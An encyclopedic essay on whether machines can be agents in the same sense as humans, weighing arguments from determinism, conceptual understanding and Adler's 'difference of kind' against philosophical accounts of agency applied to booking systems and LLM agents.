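# Whether machines can be agents in the same sense as humans: conceptual understanding, free will and the claim of a difference of kind

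## The claim and the argument for it

Whether a machine can be an agent in the same sense as a human is a question in the philosophy of mind and action. An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Diving into a lake is an action, for example, but slipping and falling in is not. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much acting requires, and AI has given the dispute a practical side. Suppose a woman in Lisbon wants to fly to Oslo. She compares the fares and buys the cheapest ticket. Her neighbour wants the same flight and types one sentence to an AI system, which searches the same fares and buys the same ticket. The two bookings look the same in the airline's records. Did the woman and the system both act in the same sense?

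One answer is that machines can be agents in the same sense as humans, or nearly so. On this view, the woman and the system each had a goal and a set of options, and each settled on the option that served the goal. If the woman is more capable in general, she only has more of a property they share, which is a difference of degree. Many philosophers, theologians and critics of AI have long disagreed. They say that the woman knew what a flight and a price are and could have decided to stay at home, whereas the system only went through the steps that its construction and input determined. They hold that the two differ in kind, meaning that she has something the system lacks altogether.

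### The argument in four premises

Writers put the case in different ways, and few of them set it out in steps. Its frame is roughly this:

1. Human agency depends on grasping concepts and on choosing freely.
2. A machine's program, input and internal state fix its output, with chance added at most.
3. Nothing whose output these factors fix grasps concepts or chooses.
4. A being that lacks these capacities differs in kind, and not only in degree, from a being that has them.

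Proponents conclude that no machine is an agent in the human sense, and that any definition of intelligence that puts people and machines on one scale is mistaken. They usually object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments, because the woman and the booking system would then each receive a score.

Here, a concept is what a thinker grasps when it can think of things as being of a type, and can reason about the type as well as respond to its instances. A turnstile responds to tickets, but the woman can also wonder whether a ticket she cannot change is worth its low price, or what would count as a ticket in a country without money. Free choice is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about whether it requires more than one future to be possible given the past. For now, we can call her choice free if it was up to her.

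The argument requires an agent to have both capacities, so showing that a machine grasps concepts does not refute the first conclusion, because the machine might still be unable to choose. Premises 1 to 3 are enough for that conclusion. The case against the single scale also needs premise 4, and the strength of that premise depends on what "a difference of kind" means. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished radical from superficial differences of kind. The argument also allows weaker senses of "agent". Its defenders can accept an engineer calling the booking system an agent, as long as nobody takes the word to mean what it means when applied to the woman.

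### What a program and a language model do

Premise 2 is the one an engineer can check. A computer program is a list of instructions, and the state of the machine running it is the contents of its memory and its place in the list. A simple program for booking the flight reads in the fares, stores the first as the lowest so far, compares each later fare with the lowest so far and keeps whichever is lower, then sends an order for the fare it has kept. At every step the current instruction and state determine the next state, so the program orders the same ticket if it is run again on the same fares.

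In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, bases his argument about free will on how computers move from one state to the next. He points out that for most computers, the total state at one time, including data and instructions, allows only one next state. Philosophers call such a system deterministic. Engineers can also build a machine whose next state depends partly on a random event, such as radioactive decay; a booking program might use one to break a tie between two equal fares. Menuge thinks this makes no difference to agency, because earlier events still set the odds and the machine has no power of its own to change them.

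Today, the neighbour's system would probably contain a large language model (LLM), which has no list of instructions about fares. An LLM is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to transform one set of numbers into another. The computer first splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Menuge's example, "mat" gets a higher probability than "aardvark" after "The cat sat on the". The software selects one token, often using a random number, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

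A training program sets the model's weights by going through an enormous amount of text and adjusting them little by little so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Developers usually train the network further on feedback about which outputs are good. To make such a model book flights, they connect it to other software. When the model produces a command in an agreed format, such as a search for Friday fares, the software runs it and adds the results to the text. The model continues from there and eventually produces the command to buy.

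So nobody has to have written the rule "order the lowest fare" into the system, and its developers may be unable to say which weights produced the result. Premise 2 still covers this case if "program" includes the weights, because the weights, the text so far and the random number together determine each token. Premise 2 leaves open whether such a process could also be understanding or choosing. Only premise 3 rules that out, and it is a philosophical claim that inspecting the code cannot confirm.

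### Descartes, Lovelace and Turing

René Descartes gave the argument an early and influential form in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He proposed two tests for telling a machine that looked and moved like a human being from a real person. One was language. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even fitting ones, such as asking what you want when you press it in one place or crying that you are hurting it when you press it in another. But he did not think it could keep arranging words in new ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can.

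Descartes's other test was the range of things a machine could do. A machine might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs, or parts, and not from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas an organ needs a specific arrangement for each action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough organs for every situation in life. He concluded that the rational soul could not have come from matter.

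Two centuries later, Ada Lovelace was more concerned with where a machine's results came from than with how much it could do. In 1843 she commented on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a calculating machine programmed by punched cards. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis but not anticipate a truth. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* takes this passage as its starting point. Applied to the flight, her remark implies that if a program finds the lowest fare, the idea of looking for it came from the programmer.

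Alan Turing had an answer to each of Descartes's objections. His mathematical work of the 1930s showed that one digital machine can imitate any other with the right program and enough memory and time, so a single mechanism does not need a separate organ for every task. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he set aside the question of whether machines can think because he found it too unclear. He asked instead whether a computer could do as well as a human being in a game of written questions and answers, which is close to an experimental version of Descartes's language test.

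Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often took him by surprise, because people do not immediately see everything that follows from what they have set down. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they had been taught. He described a machine that would learn as a child does, through reward and punishment, from a teacher who would know little about what went on inside it. He also argued that nobody could ever claim to have searched long enough to know that human conduct, unlike a machine's, obeys no laws.

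Descartes expected conversation to expose machines as machines, but defenders of the claim no longer rely on this. Menuge grants that GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and its successors can produce output that unaided people would need intelligence to produce. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of the Holy See's departments, criticises Turing's test for judging responses without regard to how the system generates them. Both texts still list things that machines cannot do, but the case now rests mainly on what produces the output. Premises 2 and 3 therefore concern the source of a machine's behaviour, not its quality.

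### Who holds the claim now

Menuge's argument depends on strong forms of all four premises. By an agent he means a being with the rational capacity to make choices for its own reasons. A machine, he argues, is an assembly of parts that can only undergo changes under given conditions; it contains no single enduring being that could start anything. He makes separate arguments about insight, infinite loops and creativity, and says the same limits "likely" hold for every "adaptive physical system", including the human brain. Since people do reason and choose, he infers that an immaterial soul does this in them, and that humans are therefore fundamentally different in kind from machines. He leans towards the view that the soul is a substance joined to the body, but he intends the arguments to suit other accounts of the soul too.

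The claim that agency requires a soul does not by itself rule out machines. Turing considered the religious objection to thinking machines and replied that building one would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. To exclude machines, Menuge must also claim that an assembly of parts is the wrong kind of thing to be, or to have, such a soul.

*Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, also places the intellect and free will in the soul, but it holds that a person's spirit and matter form a single nature. The document denies that "intelligence" can mean the same thing for people and for AI. It describes intelligence as a faculty of the whole person in humans and as a matter of function in AI. It also states that AI systems can perform tasks but cannot think. The document therefore plainly contains premises 1 and 4.

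The Vatican note contains a looser form of premise 2. The departments that issued it concede that AI systems may follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct, but maintain that these systems ultimately pursue goals that people assigned to them, through processes that designers set up. The departments do not argue that determinism excludes understanding. They reach the same result as premise 3 by pointing to what a machine lacks: a living body, a personal history, relationships, and openness to truth and goodness. Their case would therefore lose very little if someone showed that a computer was not deterministic.

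Their claim about agency is also narrower than the first conclusion, since they say that only the human being is truly a *moral* agent, one who decides freely and accepts the consequences. They quote Pope Francis's remark that a machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities", while human beings can also decide in their hearts. On these terms, the booking system chose a ticket in a technical sense but did not decide on one. Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, which carries more weight than a departmental note, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See issued it on 25 May (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

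Followers of the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, who was an atheist, defend the claim without appealing to religion. They argue that human beings think in concepts and can choose whether to make the effort. Donway (2026) gives a recent version in *Why AI's Biggest Problem May Be Its Own Rhetoric*. He appeals to introspection, through which we notice that we can focus on a question, suspend judgment or compare alternatives, and that we can also evade the work. To answer the objection that physics leaves no room for this choice, he draws on an older view of causality, which he traces to Aristotle, that a thing acts according to its nature and is not just pushed along by earlier events. On this view, a being whose nature includes the power to direct its own thinking breaks no causal law when it uses that power.

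Donway's argument depends most on premise 1, which he supports more fully than the premises about machines. He argues that forecasts of artificial agents, in the human sense, depend on a highly controversial theory of the human mind, but this does not prove that nobody could ever build one. Menuge thinks no physical system can initiate its own self-regulation, whereas Donway suggests that evolution produced a brain that can.

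### The parity reply

That disagreement about the brain matters because the most general answer to the argument, the parity reply, turns the argument's own reasoning on human beings. It has the same form whichever feature of machines is under attack:

- The argument denies agency to machines because they have some feature, for example that earlier states and inputs fix what they do.
- The human brain has that feature too.
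- So if the feature ruled out agency, no human being would be an agent.
- But human beings are agents, as the argument itself assumes. The feature therefore does not rule out agency.

When the woman chose the flight, light from the screen reached her eyes, her nerve cells fired as their chemistry and connections determined, and her finger pressed a key. No single cell knew what a flight was or chose one. The reply therefore applies to understanding as well as to choice. If parts that understand nothing can make up a person who understands, an objector needs a further reason to say that transistors cannot make up a machine that understands.

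Some scientists accept the comparison but question whether humans have free will. Donway quotes Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who held that a person's memories, ambitions and sense of free will are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells". He also cites the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who considers free will an illusion. Sapolsky would agree that the system did not freely choose the ticket, but he would say the same of the woman. Philosophy Now's *Can AI Teach Our Grandmothers To Suck Eggs* quotes the philosopher Patrick Stokes, who found the truly frightening part of AI to be the hint that "we ourselves might be unfree as well".

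The parity reply removes one reason to deny that machines are agents, but it gives no reason to think they are. A thermostat obeys the laws of physics just as a brain does, but that doesn't make it an agent.

Defenders of the claim can also reject the comparison. Menuge accepts it for the brain but denies that a person is only a brain, so he has to argue for the existence of the soul. Donway denies that earlier events determine human thinking in the way they determine a machine's output. He then has to explain what in the brain's nature makes the difference, and why no artefact could share it. A defender may instead drop the appeal to determinism and name a feature that machines have and people lack, such as having been built to pursue someone else's goals. The defender then has to show that this feature prevents machines from acting, and not just that machines have it.

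## What a difference of kind is

According to premise 4, a being that lacks concepts and free choice differs in kind from a being that has them. How much this proves depends on where the difference comes from. Mortimer Adler classified differences of kind by their source in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). He wrote mainly about people and other animals, but he thought a machine would settle the question.

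### Adler's classification

In *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), Adler illustrates a difference of degree with two runways of different lengths. Someone could always build a third runway of intermediate length. Vertebrates and invertebrates differ in kind, because an animal either has a backbone or does not, with nothing in between.

Some gaps only look like differences of kind. In a 1966 lecture, *The Continuity of Nature, Part 1*, Adler used the example of a colour spectrum with some bands blacked out. The colours on either side of a black band seem separate, but removing the band shows that they belong to a continuous series. Adler called this an apparent difference of kind, in which intermediates are possible but happen to be missing.

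A superficial difference of kind is real, but a difference of degree explains it. For example, ice is rigid and liquid water flows, but both are made of the same molecules, and ice melts when their motion passes a threshold.

A difference of kind is radical when a threshold in a shared factor isn't enough to explain it, because one of the two things has a further factor that the other lacks. If the size and complexity of the human brain fully explain conceptual thought, the difference of kind between human beings and apes is only superficial. If conceptual thought requires something else as well as the brain, the difference is radical. Adler admitted that he had no safe example from the rest of nature, because he expected someone to find an underlying difference of degree in any he chose. The human case, if it was real, would be "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature".

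Adler based his belief in this breach on an argument from Aristotle and Aquinas. The concept of a triangle applies to every triangle, so it is universal, while everything physical is particular. Adler concluded that concepts are not physical, and that the power to form them cannot belong to a bodily organ such as the brain. Judith Economos, a philosopher writing for the RAND Corporation, answered him in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). She argued that just as a person who says "triangle" makes one particular sound, a person who thinks of triangles in general may need only one particular brain state. Adler's argument works only if a particular state cannot be about a general type, and that does not follow from the fact that everything physical is particular.

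Economos also found the definitions too broad. By Adler's standard, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs radically from every other because it has its own position in space and time. Adler could avoid this by limiting which properties count, but then whether two things differ in kind would depend mostly on which properties he chose. Premise 4 has the same weakness, because "different in kind" means little until we know which property is missing and why.

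### A worked example with brackets

Computer science has a clear case of two machines that differ in kind. Brackets are correctly nested if each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. So "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. The depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at any one time.

A device with four internal states and no other memory reads brackets one at a time. Its current state and the bracket it reads determine its next state, and its final state gives the verdict. Zero, one, two, three and four opening brackets are five different inputs, but the device has only four states, so at least two of the inputs must leave it in the same state.

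Suppose the device is in the same state after two opening brackets as after four. Adding two closing brackets to each gives "(())", which is correct, and "(((())", which is not. Since the device reads the same symbols from the same state, it gives the same answer for both strings and must be wrong about one. The same reasoning applies to any two inputs that lead to the same state, and to a device with any fixed number of states. A device with a thousand states will be wrong about some string with a nesting depth of a thousand or less.

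The next device has a stack, a pile of stored symbols from which it can remove only the top one. It puts every opening bracket on the pile. At a closing bracket, it takes off the top symbol and checks that the two match. It rejects the string if they don't match, if there is nothing to take off, or if anything remains on the pile at the end. These few rules work at any depth of nesting, as long as the pile can grow without limit.

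The two devices differ in kind because the first fails at some depth and the one with the stack does not, with no intermediate case. Even with a million states, the first device would still have a limit. Adler might have called the difference superficial, because a stack is only more memory, or radical, because adding finite amounts of memory never makes it unlimited. Either way, the stack is as mechanical as the rest of the device, so a real difference of kind does not by itself establish an immaterial factor.

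It does not establish a permanent barrier either. Someone who had studied only devices with a fixed number of states could prove that none of them can check every depth of nesting. But they would be wrong to conclude that no machine can, because a device with an added stack can do it.

Every physical computer has limited memory, and so a fixed, though enormous, number of states. The difference of kind is between two designs, and it shows when someone adds memory. The program with a stack uses the extra space without any change to its rules, whereas the other device needs new rules for its new states. Similarly, most of us lose track of nested brackets after a few levels but can carry on with pencil and paper.

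### Whether "acts" has one sense

Even if a person and a program differ in kind, "agent" might still mean the same thing when applied to both. Philosophers distinguish three ways one word can apply to two things. A word is univocal when it has the same meaning in both cases, as "mammal" does when applied to a dog and a whale. It is equivocal when the meanings are unrelated, as when "bank" refers to the side of a river and to a lender. It is analogical when the meanings differ but one depends on the other, as with "healthy". A person is healthy when her body works well, and a diet is called healthy only because it helps to keep people that way.

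It is less obvious whether "flies" has the same meaning for birds and aeroplanes. Adler used this example to distinguish simulation, which achieves the same result in a different way, from replication, which also copies the method. An aeroplane does not flap its wings, but it obeys the same laws of aerodynamics as a bird. If "flies" means travelling through the air under control, it has the same meaning for both. The bird is alive and the aeroplane is not, which is a difference of kind, but it does not give "flies" a second meaning because it is not a difference in what the word means.

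The word "acts" is hardly equivocal when applied to both the woman in Lisbon and her neighbour's booking system, because a goal and a set of options help to explain both purchases. If acting means selecting an option that serves a goal, the word is univocal, like "flies". If it means deciding for reasons of one's own, the word is at best analogical, like "healthy". The system's purchase then counts as an action because it carries out the neighbour's decision, much as a diet counts as healthy because of what it does for people. The Vatican's distinction between a technical choice and a decision of the heart suggests the second reading. The facts about the booking don't settle which reading is right, because the two sides disagree about what acting requires.

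### What a conversing machine would show

Adler saw the same difficulty in the word "think". He held that machines think in some senses of the word and not in others, so he looked for an observation that did not depend on defining it. A machine is a better test than brain research or a talking dolphin because its builders know what they put into it. Brain research, he argued, could only show that the brain is necessary for conceptual thought. Talking dolphins, which the researcher John Lilly hoped to produce in the 1960s, might have an immaterial factor too.

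Adler therefore took up Descartes's challenge to build a machine that could converse, and proposed judging the machine by Turing's game. He set out the conditions in chapter 14 of the 1967 book, which a newsletter reprinted as *The Challenge to the Computer* (2004). The machine must use an ordinary language such as English as flexibly as people do. Its makers may give it "infant programming", like the connections a baby is born with, but it must learn the rest. It does not have to be alive or work like a brain.

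Adler wrote that if such a machine succeeded, the only serious conclusion would be that conceptual thought needs no immaterial factor, in machines or in people. He dismissed the alternative, that the machine itself contained an immaterial factor, as an appeal to "ghosts or pixies". The machine's success would be an observable fact that falsified his own argument, and he would have to find the error in it.

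Adler held that one success would be decisive, but that repeated failures would only make a radical difference more probable. *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), a lecture he gave in August 1967 under the same title as the book, forecasts an answer within 50 to 150 years. In *Intellect*, he still promised to admit his error if a machine conversed, though he thought it "highly improbable" that one ever would.

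Today's language models at least come close to what Adler described. They learn English from examples and can discuss subjects for which nobody prepared their answers. People still disagree about whether they have passed Turing's test, and a follower of Adler could object that no infant learns to speak from an enormous collection of other people's sentences. But Adler's criterion was the conversation itself, and he allowed the machine to differ from people "in many and various respects". Menuge denies that GPT-4 is intelligent, however good its output, so he needs a stricter criterion than Adler's.

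Adler believed that free choice requires an immaterial cause. He therefore thought that a machine able to converse would show that human beings, like machines, have no free choice.

### Three claims of different scope

People who say that machines differ in kind from human beings may mean any of three things:

- No machine that exists today has concepts or free choice.
- No digital computer could have them, whatever its program.
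- Nothing that people build could have them, whatever the materials.

Failures of current systems support the claim that today's machines lack the relevant capacities, and a single existing system that has them would refute it. Anyone who makes this claim has to check it again whenever a new system appears.

The claim that no digital computer can have these capacities needs a general argument from something all digital computers share, such as following rules for manipulating symbols. A list of failures gives it little support, just as the failures of four-state devices are little evidence about what devices with a stack can do. A digital computer that had the capacities would refute the claim, no matter when it was built, and a flaw in the general argument would leave the claim unsupported. A machine that had them but worked by chemistry would not affect the claim, which is only about digital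 computers.

Adler's thesis commits him to the widest claim. He wrote in *Intellect* that if his argument was sound, no AI machine would ever perform indistinguishably from a human being. Any artefact with the capacities would count against this claim, including what Adler called "wet computers", which would use electrochemical signals as nerves do. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of the woman's brain and body, cell by cell, a defender of the claim who thinks she is wholly physical would have to explain why the copy could not understand what a ticket is. Menuge, by contrast, can reply that the copy might have no soul.

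A digital computer that had these capacities today would refute all three claims. Proof that today's machines lack them would establish only the narrowest claim. People also have to agree on what would show that a machine has a concept. Adler thought conversation was enough. People who think a machine could converse without understanding anything will not accept any conversation as a counterexample, so they have to argue from how the machine works.

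### The objection from continuity

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the mental difference between human beings and the higher animals, however great, is one of degree and not of kind. If every generation differed only slightly from the one before, it is hard to see how any generation could have been the first to have concepts. Children raise the same problem. A newborn cannot wonder whether a ticket is worth its price, but no one can name the day on which a person becomes able to.

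In *The Continuity of Nature, Part 2*, Adler explained Darwin's view that species look separate because the varieties between them have died out. On this view, the difference between humans and other animals would be only apparent, like the gaps in a spectrum with parts blacked out. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Adler had not ruled this out. Dolphins or a lost tribe of Neanderthals might turn out to have the language of a bright four-year-old, and we can imagine other creatures with less language or more. If such intermediates are possible, the difference is apparent rather than real by Adler's own definition.

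The usual reply is that gradual change can cross a threshold, as when water warms slowly until it boils. John Deely made the related point in *The Philosophical Dimensions of the Origin of Species* (1969) that Darwin had offered a choice between kind and degree when there were three options. One of these, a superficial difference of kind, is compatible with common descent, because brains could have grown more complex gradually until a new ability appeared.

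Adler proposed that learning a word from a description is such an ability. A child who asks what a kindergarten is, and hears that children play and learn there, can use the word before ever seeing one. Adler maintained that trained chimpanzees had learned symbols only for things they had perceived, and never from a description. If he was right, people have an ability that chimpanzees lack entirely. A chimpanzee that learned even one symbol from a description would be evidence against him. Children may also be evidence against him, since a child who understands a description of a kindergarten may be unable to follow a description of a mortgage, and so seem to have only part of the ability.

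In *Man and Machine, Part 1* (1966), Adler conceded that a child cannot speak until the brain reaches a certain size, but said this shows only that the brain is necessary. That is correct, but it gives no evidence that anything besides the brain is needed.

The threshold reply preserves the difference of kind but weakens the case against machines. If brains crossed the threshold by becoming more complex, a machine might cross it too. A radical difference would rule this out for machines built only from matter, but it would also mean that the causes that produced every other species could not have produced human beings. Adler accepted this consequence and thought that only an act of God could then explain how our species began.

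## What makes something an agent

Whether a machine that differs from people can still be an agent depends on how much agency requires. Accounts of agency range from the least demanding, on which a thermostat is an agent, to the most demanding, on which a two-year-old is not. Anyone who denies that machines are agents therefore has to say which account they are using.

### Perceiving and acting

Engineers use the word "agent" most broadly. In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call anything an agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A thermostat qualifies, because it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes a passage in which they also expect agents to run on their own, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals, which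 a thermostat hardly does.

In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. As *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) recounts, the weak notion covers systems that run on their own, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and take initiative. The stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

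### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not require looking inside the system. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance. Or we can take the intentional stance, in which we ask what the thing would want and could know in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing against a chess program may know nothing about its circuits but still expects it to save its queen. For Dennett, anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

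List accepts the method but not the definition. He treats success with the stance as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

The two readings differ in how they explain a remote-controlled car that chases a cat around a garden. Anyone watching can predict the car quite well by supposing that it wants to catch the cat. On List's reading, finding the remote control defeats this evidence, and we conclude that the agent was the child holding it. Dennett can reach the same verdict, but only because the stance works even better on the child, and also predicts what happens when she goes indoors. Critics complain that his definition makes agency depend on the observer. Leonard Dung, who builds on Dennett in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that the patterns that make the stance work are objectively there in the behaviour.

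If the stance defines agency, the booking system is an agent as long as a desire for a cheap fare explains its search well. If the stance only provides evidence of agency, an opponent can argue that what we know about the mechanism outweighs it. In reply, List argues that a correct low-level description does not make a higher-level one false. For example, we explain people's votes by their preferences even though neurons fire when they vote.

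He does not extend this to every machine. We can describe a chess computer equally well as a device that moves from each position to the next by a rule, so he thinks we would be over-interpreting if we said that it chooses. He acknowledges in a footnote that if we have to mention the program's objective to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the idea of choice.

### Agents against devices

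Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis describes it by a goal, and assumes that it usually picks one of the best actions for reaching that goal. The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, then watches the system. If A is the probability of the observed behaviour on the agent hypothesis, and D its probability on the device hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives:

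P(agent) = A / (A + D)

For example, if A is 2% and D is 0.5%, the system is an agent with a probability of 80%.

In their experiment, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers all the rules that determine the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one for each balloon, with various rates of error. A and D are averages over these possibilities.

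When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When it ran in circles, the device hypothesis explained its path far better. The device hypothesis was also better when the triangle followed the walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts that path better than any of the four goals does. A triangle could take an inefficient path and still count as an agent, as one did when it reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, although 36 would have been enough.

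Another path led towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, but, judging by the reported figures, one who assumed a single goal would be almost certain that it was a device. Whether the triangle is judged to be an agent therefore depends on the hypotheses the observer considers, hence the paper's subtitle, "a relative definition of agency". It also depends on the observer's computing power. With unlimited computation, the contrast between agents and devices would be much weaker, because a device could follow the rule of working out the best action for a goal and taking it.

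The method suits Dennett's reading better than List's, since it measures how well a description serves a particular observer. The method also explains why a purely reactive system can count as an agent. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

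### Beliefs, plans and principles

Most philosophers of action care more about what produces the behaviour. On the standard theory, which Donald Davidson set out in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), people act when their beliefs and desires cause their behaviour in the right way. The woman in Lisbon wanted to go to Oslo and believed that pressing a key would buy the ticket, so she pressed it. The words "in the right way" rule out accidents. If wanting the ticket had made her so nervous that her hand twitched and hit the key, her desire would have caused the purchase, but she would not have acted. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of the right way, and Davidson despaired of giving one.

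Michael Bratman added intentions to the account of agency in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A planning agent commits to an action in advance, and the commitment guides its later thinking. Someone who intends to fly on Friday, for example, stops comparing days, works out how to get to the airport and turns down a dinner invitation for that evening.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, criticises this picture from the perspective of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its choices which actions bring reward. A system with a model of its environment can plan by simulating sequences of actions and calculating the value of each. It weighs ends and means together, so it does not have to settle on an intention before it starts planning. The abstract cites experiments with two successive choices, in which the first choice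 reflects what is likely to be available at the second. These experiments are good evidence for simulation, but they do not show that people never commit to a plan. Without any commitment, a person would have to rerun the whole simulation at every step, which would leave no time to act.

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants this desire not to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called a desire about which desire moves one to act a second-order volition, and he thought that only beings with such volitions are persons. He called a being a wanton if it acts on its desires but does not care which of them moves it. He counted very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons. He added that a wanton may be very good at reasoning about how to get what it wants.

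Immanuel Kant gave the most demanding account. He held that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law, or on principle. Such a being is autonomous in the original sense of the word, because it gives itself the law it follows. Suppose the woman has promised to visit a friend in Oslo and no longer feels like going. She asks whether she could want everyone to break promises for that reason, finds that she could not, and goes. The contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard emphasises this ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is really a reason to act.

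### Eight cases

One of Dennett's favourite examples is the digger wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was inside. The wasp pulled it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and did this about forty times. Retellings usually omit that some of the wasps Fabre tested gave up the inspection after a few rounds.

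Applying the six accounts to the wasp and seven other cases gives these verdicts, some of them open to argument:

| Case | Perceives and acts | Intentional stance | Beliefs and desires as causes | Planning | Desires about desires | Self-given principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes for Dennett, doubtful for List | Disputed | Looks ahead but makes no commitments | No | No |
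| Digger wasp | Yes | Yes, until someone moves the cricket | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Sleepwalker | Yes | In part | Doubtful | No | Not while asleep | Not while asleep |
| Toddler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only briefly | No | No |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| LLM agent on a long task | Yes | Yes | Disputed | In part | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

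A thermostat is a borderline case for the intentional stance because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is no longer than the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees", so we gain almost nothing by mentioning the goal. A sleepwalker is a harder case. She can open a door and walk around a chair, so something in her registers where they are. Yet List notes that if she causes harm, judges do not attribute it to her free will. She is still human while asleep, so the verdict must depend on how the behaviour comes about rather than on what kind of being produces it.

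The toddler and the corporation show that the accounts are not a series in which each includes the requirements of the one before. A toddler wants the cup and believes it is on the table, but she makes few commitments and has no view about which of her desires she should act on. A corporation can commit itself to a five-year budget and has procedures for changing its aims, but philosophers disagree about whether it literally wants anything. List thinks suitably organised groups do have beliefs and desires, because some of their states play the same role in the group as beliefs and desires play in a person.

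Some philosophers therefore describe agency as a profile of separate capacities rather than a ladder. Dung scores a system separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and the ability to act for reasons. On his account, a person who can move only her eyes scores low on efficacy but may score high on everything else. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representation, learning and decision-making, which organisms and machines can have to different degrees. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its profile is.

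### Language-model agents on the middle accounts

Suppose a company asks an LLM agent to find a fault in a large program. The agent reads files, writes a list of steps, changes the code, runs tests and revises the list when a test fails. On Davidson's theory, these are actions only if the agent has beliefs and desires that cause them.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide this question into whether LLMs represent the world and whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires would require. They argue with some confidence that LLMs do represent the world. In one of their examples, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time,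 although nobody had described the board to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether LLMs have stable dispositions to act, because they find the evidence from LLMs' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident about language agents, which combine an LLM with other parts such as a memory. They argue that many theories of belief and desire imply that these systems can have both. On one such theory, thinking takes place in a language of thought, which they say is English for language agents. They accept that the answer may differ on theories that require a mind to be built much like ours.

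Patrick Butlin is not convinced that language agents are agents at all. In an abstract on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, he points out that they select their outputs by querying a language model. One version of the worry is that the model may only be continuing a text about somebody who repairs programs, much as a novelist can continue a story about a thief without wanting to steal anything.

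Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because they learn to value an action for what it makes possible later, whereas systems trained by supervised learning only learn to give better responses to single inputs. A model trained only to predict the next token seems to belong to the second group. But developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where an early step is credited for a much later success. By Butlin's criterion, a model trained this way has a better claim to agency than one trained only to predict the next token.

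The repair agent's list of steps works rather like one of Bratman's intentions. The system computes each output from the text so far, so a plan in the text influences everything that follows. Nicholas Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that AI agents will also need ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at one purpose, and that most accounts of AI agency overlook this. If the agent loses track of the fault halfway through and starts tidying the code, it has not really committed itself to the plan it wrote.

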